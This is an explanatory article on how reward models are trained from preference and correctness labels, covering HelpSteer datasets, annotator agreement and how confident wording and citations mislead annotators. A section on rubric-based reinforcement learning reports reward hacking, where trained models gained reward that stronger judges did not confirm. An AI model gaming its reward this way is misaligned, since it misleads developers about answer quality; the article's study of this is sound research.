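# Training reward models on correctness and coherence rankings: what the preference data teaches

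## How reward models are trained, and what correct and coherent mean

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to measure how good the response is. Companies that build language models use these scores because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The method based on this idea is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Later systems have used variations of the approach in OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

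A reward model's score is only as reliable as the judgements the model was trained on. Readers can quickly tell whether an answer is well written, but checking whether it is true may take an hour or require knowledge they lack. The model can therefore end up rewarding good writing when its developers wanted it to reward truth.

### From prompts to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the InstructGPT recipe. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. They then collect prompts (about 33,000 for InstructGPT's reward model) and sample several responses to each. Annotators, the people who rate or rank responses, put them in order. InstructGPT's annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference pairs. A preference pair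 is two responses to one prompt, with a label for which the annotator chose and which the annotator rejected. A language model can also do the ranking, as an AI judge. Lambert estimates that this costs less than a cent per judgement, compared with a dollar or more for a human judgement.

The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the response's score. Training pushes the score of the chosen response in each pair above the score of the rejected one. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred.

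Each training example contains two texts and a single bit recording which one the annotator preferred, but not the annotator's reasons. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, point out that a person choosing between responses weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together, and that the label reduces all of these to one comparison. They warn that a model may then learn superficial patterns, such as favoring long or polite responses. Lambert adds that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. For example, an annotator shown two false answers still picks one.

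Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N, they sample N responses to a prompt, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the language model. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. This repeats for many rounds, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Scoring errors can lead best-of-N to select a bad response, but only one the language model would have written anyway. In reinforcement learning, they can make the language model produce such responses more often.

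### Preference labels and correctness labels

Some reward models never learn from preferences at all. Where the right answers are known, as in much of mathematics, developers can mark each solution right or wrong and train a model to predict the mark. An outcome reward model scores a whole solution by the probability that it is correct, and a process reward model does so for each step. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, write the ideal outcome score as

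r(x, y) = P(y is correct | x),

where x is the prompt and y the response. For a process reward model, y shrinks to the steps written so far. No comparison enters into it: one solution with its mark is a complete training example.

Outcome labels are easy to produce, since a script can compare final answers, but they are coarse. Usually every token of a solution gets the same label, based on the final answer, so, as Lambert notes, the training does not capture errors in the reasoning. Process labels can capture those errors, but they require a label for every step. In a hybrid approach, developers pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, label the correct one "chosen", and train with the Bradley-Terry formula. This has caused some confusion over names. Lambert classes the resulting model as a preference model because the training is the same, although the labels come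 from an answer key rather than from human preferences.

Reward models are easier to study in mathematics, because an answer key shows which scores are wrong. But the concern that a model will reward good writing instead of truth is greatest in general question answering, where there is no key. A finding about a process reward model for mathematics does not necessarily hold for a chat model's reward model, but it is still suggestive. If a model's scores depend on how a solution reads even when its labels recorded only correctness, labels that also reflect taste would probably not remove that dependence.

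### What the two words cover

Xu and colleagues argue, from tests on outcome and process reward models, that the models' scores track consistency more than correctness. They are disputing what they describe as the usual account, that developers train reward models to rank outputs by correctness and coherence. Such claims are hard to judge partly because "correctness" and "coherence" each have at least three meanings.

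"Coherent" may mean fluent and orderly. Lambert reprints a rubric, a list of criteria for grading responses to one prompt, that uses the word in this sense. One item requires that the response "clearly and accurately communicates information in a well-organized and coherent manner", so coherence and accuracy share a single mark. The word may also mean that a response doesn't contradict itself, with steps that agree with one another and with the conclusion, or that the response fits the prompt. Xu and colleagues use it both for the internal consistency of a solution and for the match between a solution and its question.

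A response can be fluent and self-consistent without fitting its prompt. If a flawless solution to one exercise is filed under the next, the prose is as good as before and the steps still agree, but the solution no longer fits the question. It is also no longer correct, because a response is correct only for the prompt it answers. Fit is therefore partly a matter of correctness. A reader who has never seen the question can still judge fluency and self-consistency, which together make up surface coherence.

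"Correct" also needs to be defined. A statement is factually correct if it is true. Reasoning is valid if each step follows, but invalid reasoning can still reach the right answer. One of Lambert's examples is the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. A solution that leaves out 2 and 7 and counts 9 as a prime also gets 77, so it would pass a check of the final number.

Faithfulness is agreement with a source, which may be wrong or misleading. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about when the novel *1984* was written. The supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication, and the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. They count the answer as incorrect, because he wrote it in 1948, and blame too much reliance on a true but misleading document. A strict annotator might also call the answer unfaithful, since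 "published" is not "written". To separate the two qualities, one annotator marked each sentence of an answer as faithful or unfaithful to the documents, and another then checked whether it was true. All four combinations are possible, including a true sentence that is unfaithful because it contradicts an incorrect document.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) includes prompts that ask an AI judge separately which response is more correct and which is more coherent. Separating the questions helps, but the prompts define neither word, so the judge may apply any of the senses above.

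### Four answers to one question

Suppose the prompt is "Which city is farther north, Rome or New York?" The answer is Rome, which is at about 41.9 degrees north, while New York is at about 40.7. Here are four possible responses.

| | Coherent | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Rome is farther north. It lies at about 41.9 degrees and New York at about 40.7, although New York has colder winters. | is Rome, 41.9 it has and the other 40.7 so more north, New York only colder |
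| **Wrong** | New York is farther north. Its winters are much colder than Rome's, as one would expect at a higher latitude. | New York more north I think because the cold, Rome in winter not so cold so |

The coherent wrong answer is fluent, does not contradict itself and addresses the question. It also gives a plausible reason, and nothing in the text shows that the answer is wrong.

Two hypothetical annotators can see everything. One ranks answers by correctness and uses coherence only to break ties, and the other does the reverse. The four answers make six pairs.

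| Pair | Correctness first | Coherence first |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent correct, clumsy correct | Coherent correct | Coherent correct |
| Coherent correct, coherent wrong | Coherent correct | Coherent correct |
| Coherent correct, clumsy wrong | Coherent correct | Coherent correct |
| Clumsy correct, clumsy wrong | Clumsy correct | Clumsy correct |
| Coherent wrong, clumsy wrong | Coherent wrong | Coherent wrong |
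| Clumsy correct, coherent wrong | **Clumsy correct** | **Coherent wrong** |

The two annotators give the same label to five of the six pairs. They disagree only on the last, which is a conflict pair, a preference pair in which the correct response is the less coherent one. A dataset without conflict pairs fits both annotators' priorities equally well, so a reward model could match every label in it while putting coherence first.

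The other pairs are still of some use. An annotator who didn't know which city lies farther north would have to guess between two equally well-written answers, and over many such pairs the choices would split almost evenly. The split therefore shows whether correctness affects the choices at all, but not which quality annotators favor when one answer is more correct and the other more coherent.

Conflict pairs have limits too. Identifying one requires knowing the right answer, because the annotator's label alone does not show that correctness and coherence conflict. Each pair also tests only one particular trade-off between the two. An annotator may accept a missing comma in a correct answer and still reject a correct answer that is barely readable.

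### Where checks have replaced judgement

For some tasks, developers can now replace judgements of quality with a verifiable reward, which comes from a check such as a known answer, unit tests or a proof checker. For the primes question, a script extracts the final number and compares it with 77. For programming, NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes compiling C++ solutions and running them against tests, with a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less, however well written the text around the code is. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard part of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on raw text.

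Mathematics and code remain the core tasks for verifiable rewards, but the range has grown. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists search, tool use, office work, science, structured output, safety and chat among the tasks in its verifiable-reward stage. A script has no obvious reference to check a chat reply against, so "verifiable" probably covers some judged rewards too.

Other tasks still rely on preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) keeps RLHF as a separate final stage of reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction. The later Nemotron 3.5 models combine RLHF and verifier-based training in one stage, where either a verifier or a reward model scores each sample, depending on the task.

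The Chinese company DeepSeek has moved further from the classic recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it has dropped the reward model that turns human annotations into a single score. Instead, the language model being trained grades its own responses using rubrics. DeepSeek still uses a small set of human annotations.

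Rubrics break quality into separate criteria, which an AI judge assesses one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes a drawback, which is that the method depends heavily on the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined this dependence in medicine and science. With a weak judge, training produced large gains in reward that a panel of three stronger judges did not confirm. Better judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the rubric omitted important faults, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Even with a rubric, a person or a model still has to decide whether a response is accurate.

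In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) describe three difficulties with open-ended tasks: there is no ground truth to check against, human annotation is expensive, and language models learn to exploit the flaws of learned reward models. But "open-ended" covers both tasks that have no correct answer and tasks whose correct answer takes work to find. Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, and since neither poem is correct, people can only say which they prefer. The everyday search-engine queries that Ma and colleagues collected do have right answers, but annotators needed web searches, authoritative references and specialist databases to find them. Labels for such questions reflect correctness only if annotators have the time and means to look up the answers.

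## Writing the rating instructions and choosing what to compare

Before annotation begins, developers decide what annotators should look for, whether they rate responses one at a time or choose between two, how many people judge each item, and which responses to pair. These decisions limit how much developers can learn about correctness from the labels.

In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, annotators rated coherence, accuracy and coverage (how much of the important content a summary includes) separately. OpenAI used those ratings to evaluate finished summaries, and trained the reward model on annotators' overall choices between two summaries. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told annotators to put helpfulness first when labeling the reward model's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

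### Five marks in place of one choice

A single preference label doesn't record why an annotator preferred one response to another. To capture those reasons, NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) had annotators rate each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Annotators rated each response separately to limit cost, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of responses, while the number of ratings grows only linearly. About 200 annotators in the United States rated some 37,000 responses, with one annotator per response.

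*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five marks and changed most of the rest. At least three annotators marked each response, and two more joined when the helpfulness marks differed by more than two points. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which made the marks easier to compare. The dataset is small for the field, with 10,681 prompts and two responses to each. NVIDIA published its guidelines in unusual detail, and the scales for correctness and coherence run roughly as follows.

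| Mark | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Fully accurate, with nothing necessary missing | Clear and self-consistent throughout |
| 3 | Mostly accurate, with small omissions but nothing misleading | One or two confusing places |
| 2 | A mix of correct and incorrect information | Some contradictions or passages that are hard to follow |
| 1 | Mostly wrong or incomplete | Mostly hard to follow, with some clear parts |
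| 0 | Entirely wrong, or irrelevant to the prompt | Incomprehensible |

The coherence scale measures surface coherence. The correctness scale covers truth, completeness, and whether the response did the task at all.

One example in the guidelines shows annotators how to rate correctness and coherence separately. The prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and one response blames a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness and 3 for coherence. The competing response, an ordinary list of treatments, scores higher on both. In the other example pair that NVIDIA printed, the two responses tie on both qualities. Neither pair shows annotators how to rate a clumsy correct answer and a fluent wrong one, although the full guidelines held more examples.

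Annotators also recorded their confidence in the correctness mark by ticking "unsure" when they could not verify key information. They still gave a correctness mark from 0 to 4 in these cases. The reward model learned to predict the five marks each response received, but not the annotators' confidence.

NVIDIA's annotators lacked programming expertise, so the team filtered out prompts containing code, and annotators skipped any remaining task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code. The team kept questions about subjects like medicine or history, even though an annotator might know as little about those.

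### How far annotators agreed

Wang and colleagues measured agreement in HelpSteer2 with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It can be written as

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap if their marks were paired at random).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the formula squares the difference between ratings, a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

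| Stage | Correctness | Coherence | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.465 |
| After changes to the process | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.706 |
| Final dataset | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.791 |

Part of the improvement came from clearer instructions on points that had confused annotators, such as whether to consider earlier turns of a conversation when marking coherence. Much of the rest came from filtering the data. NVIDIA kept the three annotations that agreed most, its vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and the team then dropped about 10% of the samples because their helpfulness marks still differed too much. Together, these steps removed about half of all annotations.

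Selecting which annotations to keep can raise measured agreement substantially without any new judgments. The companion dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) records the annotators' choices between the same responses. The raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three most similar choices per pair and dropping pairs with a wide spread raised it to 0.843, and removing near-ties raised it to 0.878.

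High agreement after outlier annotations are discarded is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Suppose four annotators trust a plausible claim, and a fifth looks it up and finds that it is false. Filtering would discard the fifth annotation as an outlier, and kappa would rise even though the remaining labels are wrong. The checks that come before training test whether the remaining labels record a stable preference.

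The low kappa for coherence also needs careful interpretation, because kappa falls when marks vary less, even if annotators differ by the same amount. Kappa compares the average squared gap between annotators' marks with the gap expected if marks were paired at random, which is twice their variance. In HelpSteer2, the standard deviation was 1.27 for correctness and 0.65 for coherence, so random pairing would give average squared gaps of about 3.2 and 0.84. If annotators differed by an average squared gap of 0.5 on both qualities, kappa would be 0.84 for correctness and only 0.41 for coherence.

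Something close to this probably happened. The published marks are averages over the annotators who remained, usually three. A rough calculation that allows for the averaging gives a real squared gap of about 0.8 for both qualities. In points on the scale, then, annotators disagreed about coherence no more than about correctness, but there were fewer real differences in coherence for them to agree on.

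### Two readings of a correlation of 0.94

The HelpSteer papers also report how closely each attribute's rating follows the helpfulness rating. The last row of the table below, calculated from their figures, gives the average difference in helpfulness associated with a one-point difference in each attribute.

| | Correctness, HelpSteer | Correctness, HelpSteer2 | Coherence, HelpSteer | Coherence, HelpSteer2 |
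|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean mark | 2.84 | 2.96 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Standard deviation | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Correlation with helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Helpfulness points per point | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness to the strength of newer language models. Nearly all the responses in HelpSteer2 were coherent, so factual accuracy decided which ones were helpful. If that is right, the helpfulness rating is a good stand-in for correctness, and a reward model can safely learn from it.

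Annotators may instead form one impression of a response and use it for both the helpfulness and correctness ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. The correlation would then be just as high if they hadn't checked whether the response was correct.

The increase in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 does not favor either reading, because other differences between the datasets may explain it. Correctness and helpfulness scores both varied more in HelpSteer2. This wider spread alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.92 if the variation in helpfulness that correctness does not explain had stayed the same. HelpSteer2 also averages scores from several annotators where HelpSteer had one, which reduces random error and raises the correlation further.

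The drop for coherence is largely the same effect in reverse. A correlation compares shared variation with total variation, and annotators' random errors do not shrink when responses become more alike. As real differences in coherence disappear, error makes up more of the remaining variation. The last row of the table shows that annotators did not become more tolerant of incoherence. When a response in HelpSteer2 lost a point for coherence, its helpfulness rating was lower by almost a full point on average, slightly more than in HelpSteer. Correctness dominates the correlations partly because of which responses NVIDIA collected, and might not in a dataset with more badly written answers.

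The older dataset gives some support to the idea of a single impression. Wang and colleagues found that the four other marks together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone explained 72.7% (the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness). Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63, so it could add so little only if the marks for coherence and correctness were correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Perhaps the language model behind HelpSteer did make more errors when it wrote badly, or perhaps annotators took points off for correctness because a response read badly.

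The wording of the guidelines complicates both readings, because a response that does not attempt the task gets 0 for correctness and can hardly be helpful either. Some of the 0.94 correlation therefore comes from the definitions, whatever annotators had in mind. The same overlap could explain why the kappas for helpfulness and correctness stay within 0.01 of each other at every stage.

HelpSteer2-Preference compared a reward model trained on all five marks with one trained on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model scored slightly higher, 93.0 against 92.4, on RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model must pick the better of two responses. The correctness mark apparently added little. This could be because helpfulness depended on correctness or because both marks recorded the same impression, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

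Researchers could get better evidence of whether correctness ratings depend on the facts or the prose by editing responses whose correctness they already know. They could make the prose of a correct answer clumsier without changing its facts. The correctness rating should stay the same if annotators judge correctness separately, and fall if they rate from a single overall impression. Researchers could also change one date in a fluent answer and see whether the correctness or coherence rating changes.

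One cheaper test would have one group of annotators mark only correctness and another only helpfulness, so that no one's first mark could influence their second. Both groups would still read the same polished text, so a shared impression of it could affect both marks. Another test would use the confidence answers. If correctness and helpfulness are as highly correlated among responses marked "unsure" as among those that annotators verified, checking probably isn't what produces the correlation. The experiments on annotators' errors in the next section address the question more directly than the HelpSteer marks can.

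### Turning several marks into one score

Separate marks postpone the trade-off between correctness and coherence, because selecting responses or training a language model still takes a single number. For a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Wang and colleagues combined the predicted marks as

score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Suppose two responses have the same helpfulness mark. A correct but clumsy one, with 4 for correctness and 1 for coherence, gets 3.65 from those two terms, while a fluent but wrong one, with 0 and 4, gets 1.8. The more coherent response can still win when the difference in correctness is smaller, because a two-point lead in coherence is worth 0.9 and a one-point lead in correctness is worth 0.8.

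The team searched for the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench, rather than judging how much truth should count. A different benchmark could have led to a different trade-off between correctness and coherence. Still, an explicit formula has an advantage over a single preference label because anyone can see the trade-off and change it.

### Ratings against rankings

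In HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotators first gave the five marks and then judged whether one response was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid instead of choosing between two false answers. The guidelines give the example of two wrong answers about the time in Singapore, and reserve the option for egregious cases.

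The guidelines also rank the criteria, with following instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. When criteria conflict, the higher one takes priority. An annotator who applied this order would choose the correct but clumsy answer in a conflict pair, but might also choose a false answer in the requested format over a true one that ignores it.

The strength of a preference is harder to interpret. Under the guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" when only one response is correct, but also when the responses differ greatly in readability and formatting. "Slightly better" is only for pairs with no difference in correctness or instruction-following. Slight preferences made up about a third of the dataset, or 43% of the pairs with any overall preference. If annotators followed the guidelines, much of the usable data therefore contained little information about correctness.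 The exact share is uncertain because each overall preference is an average of three choices.

Comparisons capture differences that a five-point scale misses. When two responses had the same helpfulness mark, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of rankings. It is one for matters of taste, but the benefit is less clear for correctness, because the extra distinctions may mostly concern formatting and clarity.

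In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found a much larger gap between the two methods. They showed 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, to two groups of annotators. One group rated each response from 1 to 7, and the other chose the better response in each pair or called them equal. Both groups were asked to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Rankings derived from the first group's ratings disagreed with the second group's choices on about 60% of the pairs.

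That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45% of all pairs one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of pairs, although that is a third of the pairs in which both named a winner. Some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people, since even annotators who all used rankings agreed with each other only about 63% of the time.

It is also unclear whether people give more weight to accuracy when they rate responses or when they compare them. Bansal and colleagues state that people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy in direct comparisons. However, in one of their detailed examples, two of three annotators preferred the denser response in the comparison, one of them because the other response was "kind of boring". The people giving ratings penalized the denser response for breaking the instructions.

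The evaluation format affected which reward model looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and one on rankings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 responses. Human annotators then compared the selected responses with those of an older OpenAI model. When the annotators used rankings, the responses selected by the rankings-trained model won 45.1% of the comparisons, and those selected by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. When they used ratings, the ratings-trained model did slightly better. A team that collects and evaluates its data in the same format may therefore think quality has improved when the higher score comes from the matching formats.

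The HelpSteer2 results suggest that the two formats can agree well under better conditions. The same annotators did both tasks while seeing both responses, and NVIDIA filtered the results. Preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, and the best reward models trained on each format alone scored 92.7 and 93.0 on RewardBench. The format seems to matter less than who judges, what instructions they get, and how much disagreement the developers remove afterwards.

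### Which responses to put side by side

The choice of responses determines how many conflict pairs a dataset can contain. For HelpSteer, one 43-billion-parameter model wrote all four responses to each prompt. For HelpSteer2, the two responses to each prompt always came from different sources. These included several NVIDIA models of different sizes, the open model Mixtral and, for about 6% of responses, human writers.

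Comparing responses from different sources gives annotators clearer differences to judge. But if a strong model is usually both more accurate and more fluent than a weak one, most pairs of their responses won't show which quality should take priority. Two samples from the same model are more alike in style, so correctness is more likely to decide the label. Neither approach reliably pairs a clumsy correct answer with a fluent wrong one, so developers who want such pairs probably have to write or edit them.

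### What changed in HelpSteer3

For NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to a single overall preference. They kept the same seven options but replaced the separate marks with a justification of 10 to 50 words. The dataset has more than 40,000 pairs of responses from 17 models, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

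The larger change was that annotators of science and mathematics tasks needed a relevant degree, and annotators of code needed experience as software engineers. The data now included code and, in a separate multilingual portion, 13 languages. The team encouraged annotators to check facts on the internet and banned them from using language models. These measures address a weakness of HelpSteer2 more directly than an "unsure" box does, because they improve an annotator's chance of finding out what is true. The reported kappa of 0.890 does not show whether they worked, because the team again calculated it after removing outliers and pairs with large disagreements.

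The code portion shows how a line in the rating instructions may affect a reward model. Besides the usual criteria, annotators considered whether the code had enough comments and followed an established style. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on this portion alone and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates correctness from style. When the correct response also had the advantage in length or formatting, the model picked it 94.0% of the time, the highest score of any model they tested. When the wrong response had that advantage, the model picked the correct one only 52.2% of the time, close to chance.

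It also did poorly on the benchmark's code problems, where only correctness counts. It scored 65.5%, while a model trained on the science and mathematics portion, with about half as many pairs and no dedicated code data, scored 68.5%. The researchers suspect that the instructions about comments and style were responsible. This is plausible, but they did not test it by collecting the same code labels without those instructions.

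The multilingual portion produced the opposite pattern. A reward model trained on it scored 80.0% when style favored the wrong response, while one trained on the three English portions scored 71.1%, even though the English portions together had four times as many pairs and higher agreement. The multilingual annotators came from a different vendor and some of the prompts came from a different source, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

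## What annotators go by when they cannot check an answer

The HelpSteer ratings do not show whether annotators judge correctness separately or from one overall impression. Researchers can learn more by changing what annotators see or by checking the same answers more carefully themselves.

### Which errors lower a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did both. They began with ten errors that a response to almost any prompt should avoid. A response can be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, irrelevant or out of scope (for instance, by offering to make a phone call). It can also refuse a reasonable request, state something false (which they call a factuality error), misrepresent information in the request (which they call an inconsistency), or contradict itself.

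Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, marked each error as present or absent in 900 texts. These were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, most of them by four language models. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted the equation

overall score = baseline − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀,

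where each e records whether an error is present and each w is the expected drop in score when it is. They used Lasso regression, which sets the least useful weights to zero.

Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusal had the largest, while factuality and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The four with no weight were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of the texts, so their missing weights don't mean that people tolerate harmful answers.

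The weight for factuality may be small because people noticed false statements and forgave them, or because they didn't notice them. The error marks were also less reliable for factuality, with an agreement score of 0.64 against 0.94 for refusal, and unreliable marks pull a regression weight toward zero.

In a second test, Hosking and colleagues showed annotators a response written for a different prompt, beside one that the same model had written for the prompt shown. Annotators rated the mismatched response lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as less relevant and less consistent with the request. But they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although moving a text to a different prompt changes neither its facts nor its internal consistency. The instructions had told them to judge facts regardless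 of the request and not to mark down information that was correct but irrelevant.

This is the halo effect, for which the HelpSteer ratings gave only suggestive evidence. But a mismatched response is an extreme case, and it shows only that a bad impression can lead annotators to report factual errors that aren't there. For a reward model, it would be more worrying if a good impression led them to miss real errors.

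### Confident wording and missed errors

To test that, Hosking and colleagues generated 1,500 new responses with hidden instructions about tone or language. Some told the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, others told it to sound cautious and uncertain, and another two varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers again marked the errors. Because a change of tone might also change the facts, the study's three authors, who are its "experts", checked 300 of the responses themselves to better estimate the true error rates.

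The table gives the share of responses in which each group found an error, leaving out refusals.

| Tone | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, authors | Inconsistencies, crowdworkers | Inconsistencies, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone of responses became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors while the authors found more. Crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the authors' rate in cautious responses, but at only about a tenth of the authors' rate in authoritative ones.

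The authors' percentages correspond to only 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 authoritative ones, so it is uncertain whether authoritative responses really contained more errors. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which left less room for false claims. The authors knew their own hypothesis, too, and describe their marks as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". A stricter standard would explain a gap in every row, but not why the gap widens with assertiveness, unless the authors were strictest with the most confident text.

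Annotators need no outside knowledge to find the errors counted in the inconsistency columns, because the article or product description is in the prompt and they only have to compare it with the response. Crowdworkers still reported far fewer of these errors than the authors did, especially in authoritative text, so unfamiliarity with the subject can't fully explain the gap.

Hosking and colleagues found that complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. Assertiveness correlated with overall ratings at 0.68, although good answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, wrote more assertively than the other models at the same quality rating. The models differed in other ways, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that training on preferences increases assertiveness.

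### How annotators read

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what people read while they chose between responses. Eye tracking requires special equipment, so the team blurred the text and had participants uncover it with the mouse. Three hundred people judged 1,000 pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness, with three people per pair.

Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more toward the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues conclude that people often decide partway through the text. An error in the last lines of a long answer is therefore less likely to affect the label, and those lines often contain the solution's result.

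Participants reread something in about half of the trials. They most often returned to the response they eventually chose (38% of trials), and less often to the prompt (26%) or the rejected response (25%). This looks more like confirming a choice than testing it, although rereading was associated with higher agreement between annotators.

Agreement was no lower when annotators read less of the text. This does not show that they read enough, because two people who both stop before an error will agree with each other.

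Annotators may notice an odd claim and still choose the response that makes it. In one example, someone asked for interesting flavorings for beef patties. The annotator lingered over the statement that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon" but chose the response that contained it.

### How annotators explain their choices

Some projects ask annotators to justify their choices, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found reason to doubt that such justifications reveal how people decided. Wu had 50 people each choose between the responses in 20 pairs. After four of the choices, Wu showed each participant the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked why it was better.

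Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91%. One participant had picked an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, which was swapped for a statement that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised the replacement for "specific and accurate" information and repeated the claim about brightness.

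The 91% figure can suggest more confusion than there was. AI raters sorted the 200 justifications by the text they referred to:

| Justification | Share |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9.0% |
| Described the response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21.0% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

About a third of the justifications matched the original choice, so those participants may have written from memory without rereading the page. Only about a fifth clearly defended a text the participant had just rejected. The page also showed only one response, which made a swap harder to spot than it would be on many annotation platforms.

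The experiment shows that a person can call a text accurate without having checked or preferred it. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that the annotator checked the text, unless it cites a source or a specific error. The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong, and nobody swaps responses in ordinary annotation.

### Citations as a sign of accuracy

A citation should make an answer easier to check, since the reader only has to open the link. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied whether users prefer answers whose citations actually support the text. Visitors to their website asked a question and were shown two anonymous answers from language models with web search. The site collected more than 12,000 votes.

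The researchers added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. A positive coefficient means answers with more of a feature tended to win. Users favored answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, an AI system compared each cited page with the claim it was cited for. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

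Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as genuine ones did. The simplest explanation is that users took a link as a sign of reliability and didn't open it. But these are only correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may also have been longer, which users preferred, or more thorough in other ways. "Irrelevant" citations also included pages on a related topic that didn't support the exact claim, and even a conscientious reader might accept those.

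### What checking costs

This behavior makes sense because reading and checking take time and effort. In the mouse-tracking study, participants spent roughly a third of a second per word. The average pair of responses had 272 words in total, so reading both took at most about a minute and a half, even with the mouse slowing people down. After reading them, a person knows whether the text flows, sounds confident and seems to answer the question.

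Checking facts is slow. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had 475 crowdworkers research whether single sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. The workers took about 2.4 minutes per sentence, and only 75.1% of their verdicts matched those of more careful human raters.

An average pair in the mouse-tracking study has perhaps 15 sentences. Checking them all at 2.4 minutes each would take more than half an hour. Many sentences need no checking, and one clear error may be enough to decide the choice, but the difference in time is still large.

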